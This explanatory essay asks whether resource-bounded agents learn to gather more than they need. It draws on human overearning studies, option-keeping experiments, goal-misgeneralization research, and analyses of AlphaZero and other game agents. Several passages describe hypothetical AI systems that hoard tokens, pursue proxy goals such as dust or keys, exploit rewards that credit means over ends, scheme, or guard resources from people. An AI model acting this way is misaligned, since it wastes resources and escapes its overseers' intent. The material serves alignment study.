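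A larger stockpile makes sense when the agent can't restock. If the assistant has to reserve blocks for two jobs at once, and can use any left over from the first job on the second, the best reserve is 13. This is less than twice the best reserve for one job, which is 8, because a job that needs few blocks often leaves enough for one that needs many. An agent with a long and uncertain future may therefore have good reason to hold a large reserve, but its needs per job still limit how large that reserve should be.

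### Three predictions

The claim that agents will gather resources can mean that they gather what they expect to need for the task at hand, that they keep a reserve up to some threshold, or that they hoard. In the example, researchers could tell these apart by changing one condition at a time.

| Change | Gathers when useful | Gathers to a threshold | Hoards by taking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
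| Supply rises from 10 blocks to 20 | No change | No change | Takes 20 |
| The next job will clearly need only 2 blocks | Takes 2 | Still takes 8, unless it adjusts the threshold | Takes everything |
| The price of a block doubles | Still takes what the job needs | Drops to 5 if it recalculates, otherwise takes 8 | Takes everything |
| Blocks become useless | Takes none | Takes none if it recalculates, otherwise takes 8 | Takes everything |

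The theorems about ideal agents support gathering resources only when they are useful, which includes keeping a reserve when the agent has calculated that the reserve will help. An ideal agent stops when the disadvantages of gathering another unit outweigh the benefits. We should expect more of this calculated gathering from agents that can easily forecast their needs.

An agent is more likely to learn a threshold when its needs are hard to predict but conditions are stable enough for it to reuse one number. If it keeps reserving 8 blocks after they become useless, it may be repeating a stored response, so this alone wouldn't show that it has a drive for computing time.

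Hoarding requires more specific conditions. The agent must have learned in a setting where it could rarely take too much, or where taking too much did little harm, and then move to one where supply is larger and the surplus has a real downside. The rule it learned must also carry over to the new setting, which is more likely if the agent has come to value the resource itself than if it has memorized how much to take. An agent that takes all 20 blocks isn't hoarding if the extra blocks take no effort to collect and hold and nobody else needs them, so a fair test must include a downside to taking the surplus.

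## Do people gather more than they can use?

People are capable agents with limited computation, and many seem to keep earning money after they have enough. In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would let people work far fewer hours within a century. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013), output per hour in the United States more than quadrupled between 1950 and 2012, but the average working year fell only from 1,963 hours to 1,790. This doesn't show that people earn too much, because they may be saving for retirement, emergencies or their heirs. To find out whether people gather more than they can use, researchers have to remove the reasons for keeping a surplus.

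### Earning more chocolate than one can eat

The behavioral scientist Christopher Hsee and colleagues tested whether people gather more than they can use in *Overearning* (2013). Participants listened to pleasant piano music and could press a button that interrupted it with a short, unpleasant noise. "High earners" got a chocolate for every 20 presses, and "low earners" got one for every 120. Afterwards, they could eat what they had earned, but they knew from the start that they couldn't take any leftovers home.

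High earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate only 4.3. Low earners earned 2.5. These averages imply that high earners pressed the button about 214 times and low earners about 300 times. High earners therefore pressed somewhat less, but 86 presses would have earned all the chocolate they ate. Hsee's group call this mindless accumulation, which means working until one feels tired rather than until one has enough.

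Some surplus would make sense for people who don't know how much chocolate they will want. A second experiment made surplus harmful. Participants earned jokes instead of chocolates and had to read all of them within three minutes, so each extra joke left less time for the others. The best number to earn was 6.6 on average, but people earned 11.3. When the researchers first asked people how many jokes they wanted, they earned only 6.9 and reported being happier.

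One question removed nearly all the excess, which suggests that most people had a bad stopping rule rather than a drive to collect jokes. *When enough is not enough* (2020) found overearning again in later experiments. People overearned less the second time they did the task, but they didn't stop entirely. Greedier people overearned more, and a follow-up survey suggested that this was because they found the pursuit of wealth more important, not because they minded the work less. Some people may therefore have something closer to a drive to accumulate.

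### Collecting points

People often work for a medium, such as points or money, that has no value of its own but can be exchanged for things that do. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee (2003) studied how such a medium affects people's choices. In one experiment, summarized in AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, students could work six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. Other students earned points for the same tasks, with more points for the longer one, and could exchange them for the same ice cream. The longer task was more popular when students earned points, although the points could not be exchanged for anything extra.

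A medium can also make an uncertain reward look certain, or make diminishing returns look steady. Suppose each hour of work earns 100 points, and 100 points buy a meal. The third meal of the evening is worth much less than the first, but each hour still earns 100 points. An assistant that values every block of computing time equally makes the same mistake of overlooking diminishing returns.

Money can have similar effects. Spiller and Ariely (2020) note that people respond to the stated amount of a wage or price even when its real value is the same. But none of this shows that people would keep collecting points after learning that they had become worthless. People may use the number of points as a quick way to compare options without wanting points for their own sake.

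### Paying to keep doors open

Options can also be worth keeping, since any of them might prove useful. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, tested whether people keep too many. They gave 157 people a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room, and 100 clicks to use. A click inside a room paid a random amount, averaging 3 cents in every room. Clicking on another door moved the player to that room but paid nothing.

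In one version of the game, the doors were always available. In the other, a door vanished for good if the player ignored it for 15 clicks. People switched rooms 7.47 times on average when the doors were permanent and 16.70 times when they could vanish. Compared with staying in one room throughout, switching reduced earnings by 8% in the first version and 14% in the second.

Players who don't know what the rooms pay have a good reason to explore, so in a second experiment Shin and Ariely told some players that all the rooms had the same average payoff, and let others practice first. Neither change significantly reduced the effect of vanishing doors. In a third experiment, charging 3 cents per switch didn't significantly reduce it either.

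The fourth experiment resembles a devaluation test. The rooms now paid different amounts, and some players could bring back a vanished door for a fee. When the fee was zero, losing a door did no harm, so players had no reason to use clicks to prevent it.

| What happened to neglected doors | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| They stayed open | 6.06 |
| They vanished for good | 12.76 |
| They vanished, but reopening was free | 10.38 |
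| They vanished, and reopening cost 6 cents | 13.00 |
| They vanished, and reopening cost 30 cents | 12.12 |

Shin and Ariely concluded that people were mainly avoiding the unpleasantness of losing an option rather than trying to stay flexible. But only 91 people took part across the five conditions, and some may not have realized that a door vanishing did them no harm, since they could reopen it for free.

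Later experiments replicated the basic effect but made it look less irrational. *When to Walk Away* (Ejova, Navarro and Perfors, 2009) used nine options and found that people gave up poor ones more readily when the differences were easier to notice. In *Foraging for Alternatives* (Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer, 2014), 63 students played slot machines in three imaginary casinos. The researchers told them that payoffs would stay the same in one casino, rise with use in another and fall with use in the third, but use actually had no effect.

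In the casino that students believed was stable, the threat of losing machines raised the number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. The increase was much larger in the casino where they expected payoffs to fall, which makes sense because people need alternatives if their current option is running out. But the threat also increased switching where students expected payoffs to rise, even though it would have been better to keep using the same machine. Neth and colleagues suggest that this habit may still be sensible, since people can rarely be sure an option will never get worse.

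*Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task* (Navarro, Tran and Baz, 2018) compared about 700 people with a learning model that tracks how much reward each option is likely to give and how uncertain that estimate is. Each game had six options and 50 clicks. When options couldn't vanish, the model predicted how often people would choose well, without being fitted to their choices. When options could vanish, people typically finished with three or four left, while the model finished with one or two. People kept fewer options as they played more games, but always more than the model did.

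Limited computation could explain this. An agent that knows its planning is limited may keep options as a hedge against needs it can't foresee, which Navarro and colleagues propose as one possible explanation. Without that knowledge, an agent that plans only a few steps ahead should readily let poor options go, because it can't see how they would become useful.

Their data also suggest that people used a rule that didn't quite suit the game. Compared with the model, people became steadily more likely to choose an option as the number of clicks left before it vanished fell from 15, even while it was in no immediate danger. Outside the game, risk often does increase as a threat gets closer.

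### Agents that are hard to satisfy

People get used to improvements in their lives and compare what they have with what they want. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether these tendencies could help an agent learn. They simulated agents that searched a grid for food, and looked for the internal reward that led an agent to collect the most. Each internal reward had the form

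*w*₁*r* + *w*₂(*r* − *Q*) + *w*₃(*r* − ρ)

where *r* is the reward from food, *Q* is the value the agent has learned to expect from the action, and ρ is an aspiration level set by the designer. The weights determine how much the agent cares about food itself, about exceeding its expectations, and about exceeding its aspiration. The table gives the average amount of food collected by the best agent of each kind.

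| Environment | Food only | Comparison with aspiration | Comparison and expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays in one place (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) | 840 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

The comparison helps because it makes the reward negative on every step without food. Places the agent has already searched soon get negative values, while places it hasn't visited still have a value of zero, so it explores. The expectation term helps when the food moves, because an agent that expected food and finds none gets an especially low reward and gives up on the old location sooner.

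What makes these agents successful also makes them dissatisfied, if their internal reward measures happiness, as Dubey and colleagues assume for the sake of argument. In another task, agents chose among ten options whose payoffs kept drifting. The best strategy was to raise the aspiration level at every step. An agent that did this earned 34,609 points, compared with 32,220 for one that made no comparisons, but its internal reward kept falling. When all the options were almost equally good, comparison made agents less satisfied without increasing their earnings.

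Dubey and colleagues connect these results to overconsumption but didn't simulate it. Their agents couldn't store anything, and the food never ran out. The formula gives no clear reason to expect stockpiling either. If a task continues indefinitely, subtracting a fixed ρ at every step lowers the total reward of every policy equally, so it changes how the agent learns but not which policy is best.

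Constant dissatisfaction can keep an agent searching without making it save what it finds, and the expectation term could even discourage saving. Once learning has settled, this term has the same effect as dividing the discount factor γ by 1 + *w*₂. With γ = 0.99 and *w*₂ = 0.1, the agent acts as if γ were 0.9, so it gives much less weight to distant rewards.

### When animals stop storing food

Biologists call any storing of food "hoarding", even if an animal stores only what it needs. In 1978, Malte Andersson and John Krebs showed that natural selection favors storing food only if the animal that stored it is more likely than others to recover it. Otherwise, animals that store nothing get just as much of the food without doing the work.

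How much is worth storing depends on spoilage, theft and the length of the season. Moderate losses call for a bigger store, but severe losses can make storing pointless. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bird needs one stored nut on each of 100 winter days. Each nut it eats provides 10 units of energy, and storing one takes 2 units. If half the nuts rot or get stolen, a stored nut provides 5 units on average, and the bird should store about 200. If nine out of ten are lost, a stored nut provides only 1 unit on average, and the bird should store none.

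Money doesn't rot, banks protect it from theft, and people can use it in any season. A tendency to store things that works well for nuts could therefore lead people to store too much money, unless something else makes them stop.

### Why people accumulate

The best explanation for why people overearned chocolates and jokes is that they overgeneralized a rule of working until they are tired. People can usually keep what they earn, so following this rule seldom leaves them with a useless surplus. This explanation also fits the finding that people overearned less when they thought about how much they wanted or did the task again.

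People keep options open partly as insurance against uncertainty, since they switched more when they expected their current option to run out. But that doesn't explain why high earners earned more than twice as much chocolate as they ate when they couldn't take any home. *Further tests of the scarcity and luxury hypotheses* (2021) found that people from better-off childhood homes tended to be greedier, which counts against the idea that greed comes from growing up with too little.

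Status could explain why some people never feel they have enough money, because their rank depends on what others have. It doesn't explain well why people earn chocolates they have to leave behind. Dubey and colleagues left out comparisons with other people, so their simulations don't test the status explanation.

People might want chocolate because of an inherited appetite, but they can't have evolved a specific appetite for points or for doors in a computer game. They could have evolved more general tendencies, such as a dislike of losing things. Shin and Ariely mention evidence that even pigeons prefer to have a choice.

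These experiments were short and the stakes were small, so they are better evidence about how people decide when to stop than about why some people spend their lives accumulating wealth. Hsee presents the link to real life only as a possibility.

### What could carry over to an artificial learner

An artificial learner can overgeneralize a rule such as "take everything" without an evolutionary history. It may also choose by the number of tokens rather than by what it can do with them, if the number was a good guide in training. Like people, it could also keep options open. For example, a software assistant might keep three half-finished repairs because it can't tell which will work, although training should discourage this if maintaining them uses too many tokens.

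Hunger and competition for social rank depend on human evolution and society, so limited computation alone is no reason to expect them in an AI system. A language model could still pick up human attitudes to money from its training text, but this would be imitation rather than a consequence of limited computation. The dissatisfaction in Dubey and colleagues' agents came from an internal reward that the designer gave them, and ordinary training may not produce anything similar.

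Tiredness doesn't carry over to software either, which could make overgathering worse. Hsee's participants eventually got tired of pressing the button, but an assistant that has learned to keep gathering will stop only if it has also learned when to stop or reaches a limit someone else has set. Researchers could try Hsee's remedy by asking the assistant, before it starts gathering tokens, how many the job needs. If it then takes only that many, it probably had a bad stopping rule. If it gives a sensible estimate and still takes far more, a drive to gather becomes a more likely explanation.

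## When does a means become an end?

An assistant that estimates a repair job will need 20,000 tokens and then takes 100,000 seems to want tokens for their own sake. This behavior could have three causes. The company may have rewarded the assistant for having tokens. The assistant may have stored a value for tokens when they were useful and never revised it. Or tokens and good repairs may have occurred together so reliably in training that it learned to pursue tokens. Identifying the cause matters because a remedy for one can make another worse.

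### Rewards that credit the means

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for itself, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it leads to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied what happens when a reward mixes the two. Their example has three states:

- *The common state* earns 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε on each step.
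- *The instrumental goal* earns −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- *The terminal goal* earns a large reward *M*. The agent then returns to the common state.

The best policy is to always move, but a slight confusion can ruin it. Suppose ε is 1/98 and *M* is 1,001 (invented figures). A full loop then takes 100 steps on average, 98 of them in the common state, and earns 1,001 − 1 = 1,000 points, or 10 per step. An agent that stops at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

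The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because value includes what comes later. Compared with being in the common state, being at the instrumental goal is worth 980 points, since it saves 98 steps of waiting at 10 points each. Being at the terminal goal is worth 991. Now suppose the designer's reward puts a little weight, β, on value:

designer's reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

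Marklund and colleagues call β the degree of conflation. The table shows what an agent does if it maximizes the designer's reward.

| β | Credit for the instrumental goal | Credit for the terminal goal | Credit per step if it keeps moving | Credit per step if it stays at the instrumental goal | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 1,001 | 10 | −1 | 10 |
| 1% | 8.81 | 1,000.9 | 10.10 | 8.81 | 10 |
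| 2% | 18.62 | 1,000.8 | 10.19 | 18.62 | −1 |
| 100% | 980 | 991 | 19.71 | 980 | −1 |

The agent switches from moving to staying when β reaches about 1.1%. At 2%, it still gets more than 50 times as much credit for the terminal goal as for the instrumental goal, but it can collect the smaller credit on every step and the larger one only once every 100 steps.

A bigger prize doesn't help, because it also raises the value of the state that leads to it. Marklund and colleagues proved that for any β above zero, the agent will stay at the instrumental goal if *M* is large enough and ε small enough. An ε below β/3 and an *M* above 9/β² are sufficient, though the figures above show that the agent can stay there even when these conditions aren't met.

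They identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to this mistake: states with high reward are hard to revisit, and some state with high value but little reward is easy to revisit. In the example, removing either property prevents the mistake. If the agent couldn't stay at the instrumental goal, it would collect that credit once per loop and keep moving. If it could always leave the common state at the first attempt, a loop would take three steps, and even a β of 100% wouldn't make it stay.

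An assistant can hold a large token balance at every moment, but it finishes a difficult repair only occasionally. Rewarding it for each moment it holds tokens is therefore riskier than using a potential-based bonus, which rewards it for gaining tokens and takes the reward back when it spends or loses them.

Designers can make this mistake without intending to reward a means. Many AI systems learn their reward from people's choices between short excerpts of behavior. A person who prefers an excerpt may like what happens in it or where it is heading, just as someone who orders vegetables may enjoy them or only want to be healthy. The common learning method assumes that people judge only what happens in the excerpt. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people do consider where things are heading, and compare single steps from the same state, the learned reward equals value plus a constant,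 given unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states. This corresponds to the last row of the table. Longer excerpts produce a mixture of reward and value.

They discuss an earlier experiment in which an agent learned the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward of this kind. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment begins with resisting a compulsion for perhaps a minute and builds up from there. If the therapist's learned reward includes these short exercises, it can keep getting reward by repeating them, but it would get no more from a patient who was cured and left.

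The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. But the advice to check whether an agent can repeatedly collect credit for a means without going on to the end still applies beyond that example.

### Stored values that go out of date

Even with a correct reward, an agent may go on valuing something that has stopped being useful. The assistant in the earlier example buys blocks of computing time at 1 point each and values every block at 2. If blocks become useless and the assistant corrects its stored value by a tenth of the error after each purchase, the value falls to 1.06 after six purchases. After the seventh it is 0.96, which is below the price, so the assistant stops buying. If the company has switched off learning, the value stays at 2 and the assistant keeps buying.

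*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) notes that developers commonly stop training a system before they release it, and that further training can come too late. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to chop down trees felled all of them before it could learn to leave some to grow back.

An agent that calculates what blocks are worth doesn't need such experience. It buys them because it believes they will help, so it can stop as soon as it learns that they won't. Storing only the number 2 saves that calculation but discards the belief the number was based on. A bounded agent could instead store a brief reason, such as "unused blocks carry over", which takes more memory but lets it recognize when to recalculate.

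### Goals that matched the objective in training

In the remaining case, the reward is correct but the agent learns to pursue something else. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers trained networks that search for the plan that best serves a goal represented inside the network. Training selects a network for its behavior, so this goal may be a proxy that correlated with the real objective during training.

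One of their examples is a cleaning robot that values the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well as long as the floor is the easiest source of dust, but given the chance, it will vacuum the soil out of a potted plant. As in CoinRun, where the coin is at the end of the level during training, you can't tell from the training scores which goal the agent has learned.

Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why limits on an agent favor proxies, the most important here being that proxies save thinking time. Once training has selected for proxies that usually serve the objective, the agent can pursue them without working out why they help. They imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes and has to reason that stubbing a toe would slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which a child who dislikes pain doesn't have to do. The proxy doesn't have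 to be perfect, because the agent can use the computation it saves to make better plans.

A penalty on thinking time makes training less likely to produce a network that searches among plans, since ready-made rules are faster. But if training does produce such a network, the penalty makes it more likely to pursue a proxy.

A limit on complexity also favors proxies, because there are far more proxies than true objectives, and some will be simpler to represent. For example, early humans could sense food and pain directly but could not observe DNA. Finally, an agent may learn proxies first, because it has to learn how its actions affect the proxy before it can benefit from learning how the proxy affects the objective.

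These are arguments rather than experimental results, and they don't apply equally well to a software assistant. Hubinger and colleagues say the real objective takes more memory to represent when the agent's input contains little information about it. The complexity argument is therefore weaker here, because a company can tell the assistant in plain words that it wants working repairs, and a language model already has some concept of what those are. The argument about thinking time still applies, because even an assistant that represents the company's goal exactly has to work out how 10,000 more tokens would contribute to it.

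Ngo and colleagues predict that, other things being equal, an agent will learn the proxy that correlates most consistently with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce a goal of acquiring them. Ngo and colleagues also expect some goals to generalize broadly because a goal with fewer restrictions can be simpler to represent. "Follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English", and by the same reasoning, "get tokens" is simpler than "get tokens until there are enough for this job".

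But reward often correlates with having enough of a resource rather than as much as possible. In the example of the blocks of computing time, reserving more than eight lowered the score. Ngo and colleagues allow that an agent could learn a general goal together with narrow exceptions for cases where the correlation fails. Such exceptions might be enough to prevent hoarding in this example.

An AI might also learn to pursue proxies other than resources. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses a similar appeal to simplicity to argue that an AI may pursue high reward itself, or its own deployment. A token balance can hardly track the score better than the score itself does. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, observe that competing predictions about what AI systems will want share the justification that each motive would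 produce behavior that training rewards. That justification alone can't tell us which motive an AI system will have.

### Do instrumental goals harden into final ones?

Some researchers doubt that the line between means and ends is sharp. In their view, a person starts with a few simple values and finds strategies for achieving them. These strategies become values themselves, which lead to further strategies. The researchers compare this to the genes for chlorophyll, which evolution can hardly replace because so many later genes depend on them. A means that other habits and plans depend on would be similarly hard to give up, even after its original purpose was gone.

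Some human values do seem to form when a means proves useful again and again. But repeated usefulness isn't sufficient to turn a means into an end, since plenty of people work at a job for decades without coming to love it. It also isn't necessary for valuing something, since people can love something the first time they try it.

In *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, Turner suggests that trained agents might come to prefer power for its own sake, in addition to seeking it as a means. A commenter objected that this still sounds instrumental, because seeking power works so often that an agent could become biased towards it. A devaluation test could distinguish the two accounts. Once power has clearly stopped being useful, an agent that is merely biased should stop seeking it, while an agent that wants power for its own sake should continue.

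Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, explains that pressure to adapt to many different environments could push an agent toward explicit reasoning about which means serve which ends, while pressure to act quickly in a narrow range of situations could push it toward local rules of thumb. A bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts would lead to bad trades in cryptocurrency. Carlsmith expects even very advanced AI systems to keep some rules of this kind, because their resources and experience will also be limited.

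An agent built largely from such rules may have no clear division between its goals, beliefs and skills. Carlsmith compares two equally able workers on a factory farm. One supports animal rights and works there to earn money for charity, and the other loves the work itself. The second would probably do the job better, because the first can't stop feeling compassion for the animals. By analogy, training might favor an agent that values a useful activity for its own sake. But the first worker struggles because one of their values conflicts with the job, and an assistant that gathers tokens only to fix bugs needn't have such a conflict.

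Wentworth and Lorell (2025) take the most optimistic view in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*. They imagine a cook who only wants to bake one chocolate cake and has run out of cocoa powder. If getting cocoa were the cook's final goal, the cook wouldn't care if the oven melted afterwards. But since the cocoa is for the cake, the cook has reason to protect the oven, the eggs and the milk. An instrumental goal therefore brings implicit constraints against damaging whatever else the final goal needs.

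A restaurant chef who wants the business to succeed should also leave clean plates and counter space for the other chefs, because the chef doesn't know what customers will order next. Taking them all would help the chef make one cake but hurt the restaurant. Wentworth and Lorell hope to build AI systems whose goals are all instrumental like this, with no terminal goal above them.

Critics replied that the chefs cooperate because they share a final goal, and that an AI system with a different goal might learn to guard its resources from people. Another reply was that many different goals may call for roughly the same constraints, so an agent that respected them would not interfere with most other agents. Nobody in the exchange showed that these shared constraints exist.

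Even an agent that shares the restaurant's goal needs computation to work out what its constraints are. One commenter noted that checking every action against the final goal takes far more computation when an agent pursues several subgoals at once. The agent could instead limit itself to small, reversible changes. Another commenter suggested that the agent charge each subgoal an internal price for the resources it uses, based on what other subgoals could have done with them. An assistant with accurate prices would stop gathering tokens once they were more useful for another job. But these prices are themselves stored values that go out of date when conditions change.

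Wentworth and Lorell are therefore right about an agent that keeps track of why it wants something. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training may produce an agent that doesn't, because keeping track uses time and memory. Which view applies to a particular agent depends on how much it gains in training by remembering what its means are for.

### What keeps a means tied to its purpose?

Varied training should help, because it includes situations where pursuing the means does not serve the end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) measures how many such situations an agent needs. In one of its games, a simulated mouse collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was useful. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep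 Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) had already found that agents trained where keys are scarce gather far more than they can use. It suggests that agents learn to value keys partly because they encounter keys more often than rewards.

With ordinary training, the mouse gave keys too much priority unless at least about 10% of its training levels had surplus keys. In a game where the mouse had to reach cheese that usually lay on a dish, putting the cheese elsewhere in 1% of training levels was enough to stop the mouse from heading for the dish instead. Training for much longer helped only slightly in that game.

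An agent can therefore learn to pursue a means as an end even when the means and reward are not perfectly correlated. If the two diverge in 1% of levels, an agent that pursues only the means loses at most 1% of the best possible score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training that stops within 1% of the best score gives no guarantee against such an agent.

They then tried choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best score possible on that level. An agent that ignores its real goal has high regret exactly on the levels where pursuing the means doesn't achieve the end, so it gets more practice on them. The most flexible version of this method worked in all three of their games, even when as few as 1 in 100,000 of the levels it drew on were of this kind. But this version used the exact best score for each level. When the researchers estimated that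 score from the agent's own attempts, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys. The agent seldom did well on levels with few chests, so the estimated best scores for those levels were too low, which made its regret look smaller than it was.

More training can correct a stored value if the agent experiences the means being useless, but more training on the same narrow tasks does little to change a learned proxy goal. If the reward itself credits the means, more training can do harm, because an agent moving around Marklund and colleagues' three states may eventually learn that staying put earns more credit.

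An agent that reasons explicitly can drop a useless means without retraining. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, told a language model what keys and doors do and had it walk through a grid to a goal. It took the key in every run when a locked door blocked the way, and in only 17% when there was no door. But when a useless key lay on one of two equally short paths, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The model mostly left the key alone when fetching it meant a detour, and tended to take it when it was on the way. This looks more like a weak bias towards keys than a drive to get them.

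Reasoning only helps if the agent has the right goal. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that predicts the results of its plans and scores them with an internal reward. If that reward is biased, better predictions make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

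## What shortcuts have been found in trained game-playing agents?

Games are a good place to check which shortcuts resource-bounded agents learn, because researchers can look inside an agent's network, change how long it computes before each move, and give it the same position many times.

### Counting pieces

A chess game often lasts 40 moves or more. A program that looks three moves ahead from the opening finds hardly any checkmates, so if it scored only wins and losses, almost every move would get the same score. It needs a stand-in for winning, and the traditional one is material, the total value of a player's pieces. A pawn counts as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9.

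Material works well because it meets the conditions for a good resource rule: the program can detect it without calculating, it lasts until the opponent captures it, and it helps with nearly any plan.

But counting material can lead a program to reject a winning move. Suppose a player can give up the queen for a pawn and then force checkmate two moves later. A program that looks only as far as the opponent's reply calculates a loss of 8 points and rejects the move. A program that looks two moves further finds the checkmate, which outranks any amount of material. If the attack takes 15 moves to succeed, searching a little deeper won't help, and the program needs a better measure of the position, such as one that also includes how exposed the enemy king is.

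For decades, engineers wrote these stand-ins by hand. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a chess program's score combines material with king safety, piece activity, pawn structure and other features. Stockfish, a leading program, dropped its handwritten formula in version 16.1 and relies on a neural network instead. *PAWN* (2026) estimates that after this and other advances, the original Stockfish would win none of 100 games against the newest version.

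### What AlphaZero learned about material

AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed in the late 2010s, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network estimates the game's result from the current position and suggests promising moves, and a tree search uses both. Training compared the estimate only with the actual result, so AlphaZero was never rewarded for capturing pieces.

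McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, followed AlphaZero's network through a million training steps. At each stage, they used the difference between the two sides' pieces to predict the network's estimate of a position, and looked for the piece values that predicted it best. They did the same with broader concepts from an older version of Stockfish.

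| Training steps | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | Material becomes important to the estimate |
| 25,000–60,000 | Standard openings appear |
| 32,000 onwards | King safety, threats and mobility start to matter |
| About 128,000 | Piece values come close to the traditional ones |

The former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik independently compared versions of AlphaZero, using 100 games from each pairing. The version at 16,000 training steps had a crude grasp of material and lost pieces in bad exchanges. The version at 32,000 steps had a solid grasp of material but underestimated the attacks and long-term sacrifices of the version at 64,000. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero was better at judging which attacks would work, and it sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended, and won with the extra material.

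AlphaZero therefore learned the simple proxy, material, first, as Hubinger and colleagues' argument about proxies would predict, but later learned when to disregard it. Material appears to be a means to winning, which AlphaZero can override when the network's estimate favors a position with fewer pieces or when the search finds a win that the estimate missed.

McGrath and colleagues measured correlations, so even a perfect match with the traditional piece values wouldn't show that the network counts pieces. They also found that the difference in piece counts was easier to read from the trained network's early layers than from its later ones. The network may use this difference as an intermediate step and then discard it, or the later layers may store it in a more complicated form.

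The best stand-in also depends on what the rest of the program calculates. A piece count is unreliable halfway through an exchange of queens, when one side is briefly a queen ahead. Stockfish searches further during exchanges, so its formula could ignore this problem, but AlphaZero's search has no such rule. The researchers used AlphaZero's network to predict Stockfish's score and examined the largest errors. In all 12 of these where the prediction was too favorable to White, White could capture Black's queen. AlphaZero's network had apparently learned to account for captures that Stockfish leaves to its search.

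AlphaZero's move suggestions are a second shortcut, similar to stored responses. Before training, the network gave all 20 possible first moves about the same probability. After training, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven or eight equally likely moves. Discarding bad moves lets the same amount of search look further ahead, which McGrath and colleagues think is why AlphaZero learned short-term tactics before long-term strategy.

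Later research examined Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that also learns by playing itself. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that its network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, even without a separate search. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override this look-ahead on some puzzles, so a shortcut can determine the move even when the network has already looked ahead.

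### Rewards that evolved in capture the flag

In the video game Quake III Arena, two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play the game in teams of two. Each agent takes 4,500 actions per match, and agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing.

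The researchers gave each agent an internal reward for 13 events, such as picking up the enemy flag, tagging an opponent (which sends that opponent back to base), or having a teammate capture a flag. This was a large-scale version of the optimal reward problem, with winning as the designer's objective. Thirty agents trained together, each with its own weights on the events. When an agent fell far enough behind another, it copied the better agent's network and event weights, sometimes with random changes of 20% to the event weights.

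Early in training, the agents put a large weight on picking up the enemy flag. That weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture doubled. Picking up the flag is the first step towards scoring, so a strong reward for it probably helps new agents most, while agents that can already do it gain more from learning to defend.

To measure teamwork and navigation, the researchers also had pairs of agents collect flags on unfamiliar maps without opponents.

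| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Game's standard points, playing only against itself | 9 |
| Game's standard points, in a population | 14 |
| Evolved rewards, in a population | 23 |
| Evolved rewards and a network that works at two speeds | 37 |

The second and third rows isolate the effect of the evolved rewards, which raised the score by about 64%. Some of this gain may have come from the initial rewards rather than evolution, because the standard points covered only six of the 13 events, while the evolving agents started with a reward or penalty for every one. In the full game, the complete agents became much stronger than strong human players, whereas agents that used the standard points and played only against themselves never reached that level.

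Jaderberg and colleagues also decided in advance which events to reward and which to penalize. Random changes of 20% can make a weight larger or smaller but can't turn a reward into a penalty. The experiment could therefore show how much to reward a flag pick-up at each stage, but not whether agents would do better if it were penalized.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game or procedure for planning.

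The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity at each square, whether the agent would later step there or push a box from there, and in which direction. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. To test whether the agent follows these routes, the researchers edited them. In levels with a short and a long path, they marked the short path as one the agent would never take and inserted the first step of the long one. The agent then took the long path in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer edited, compared with about 30% after random edits. Similar edits made it push a box the long way in 56% to 81% of attempts.

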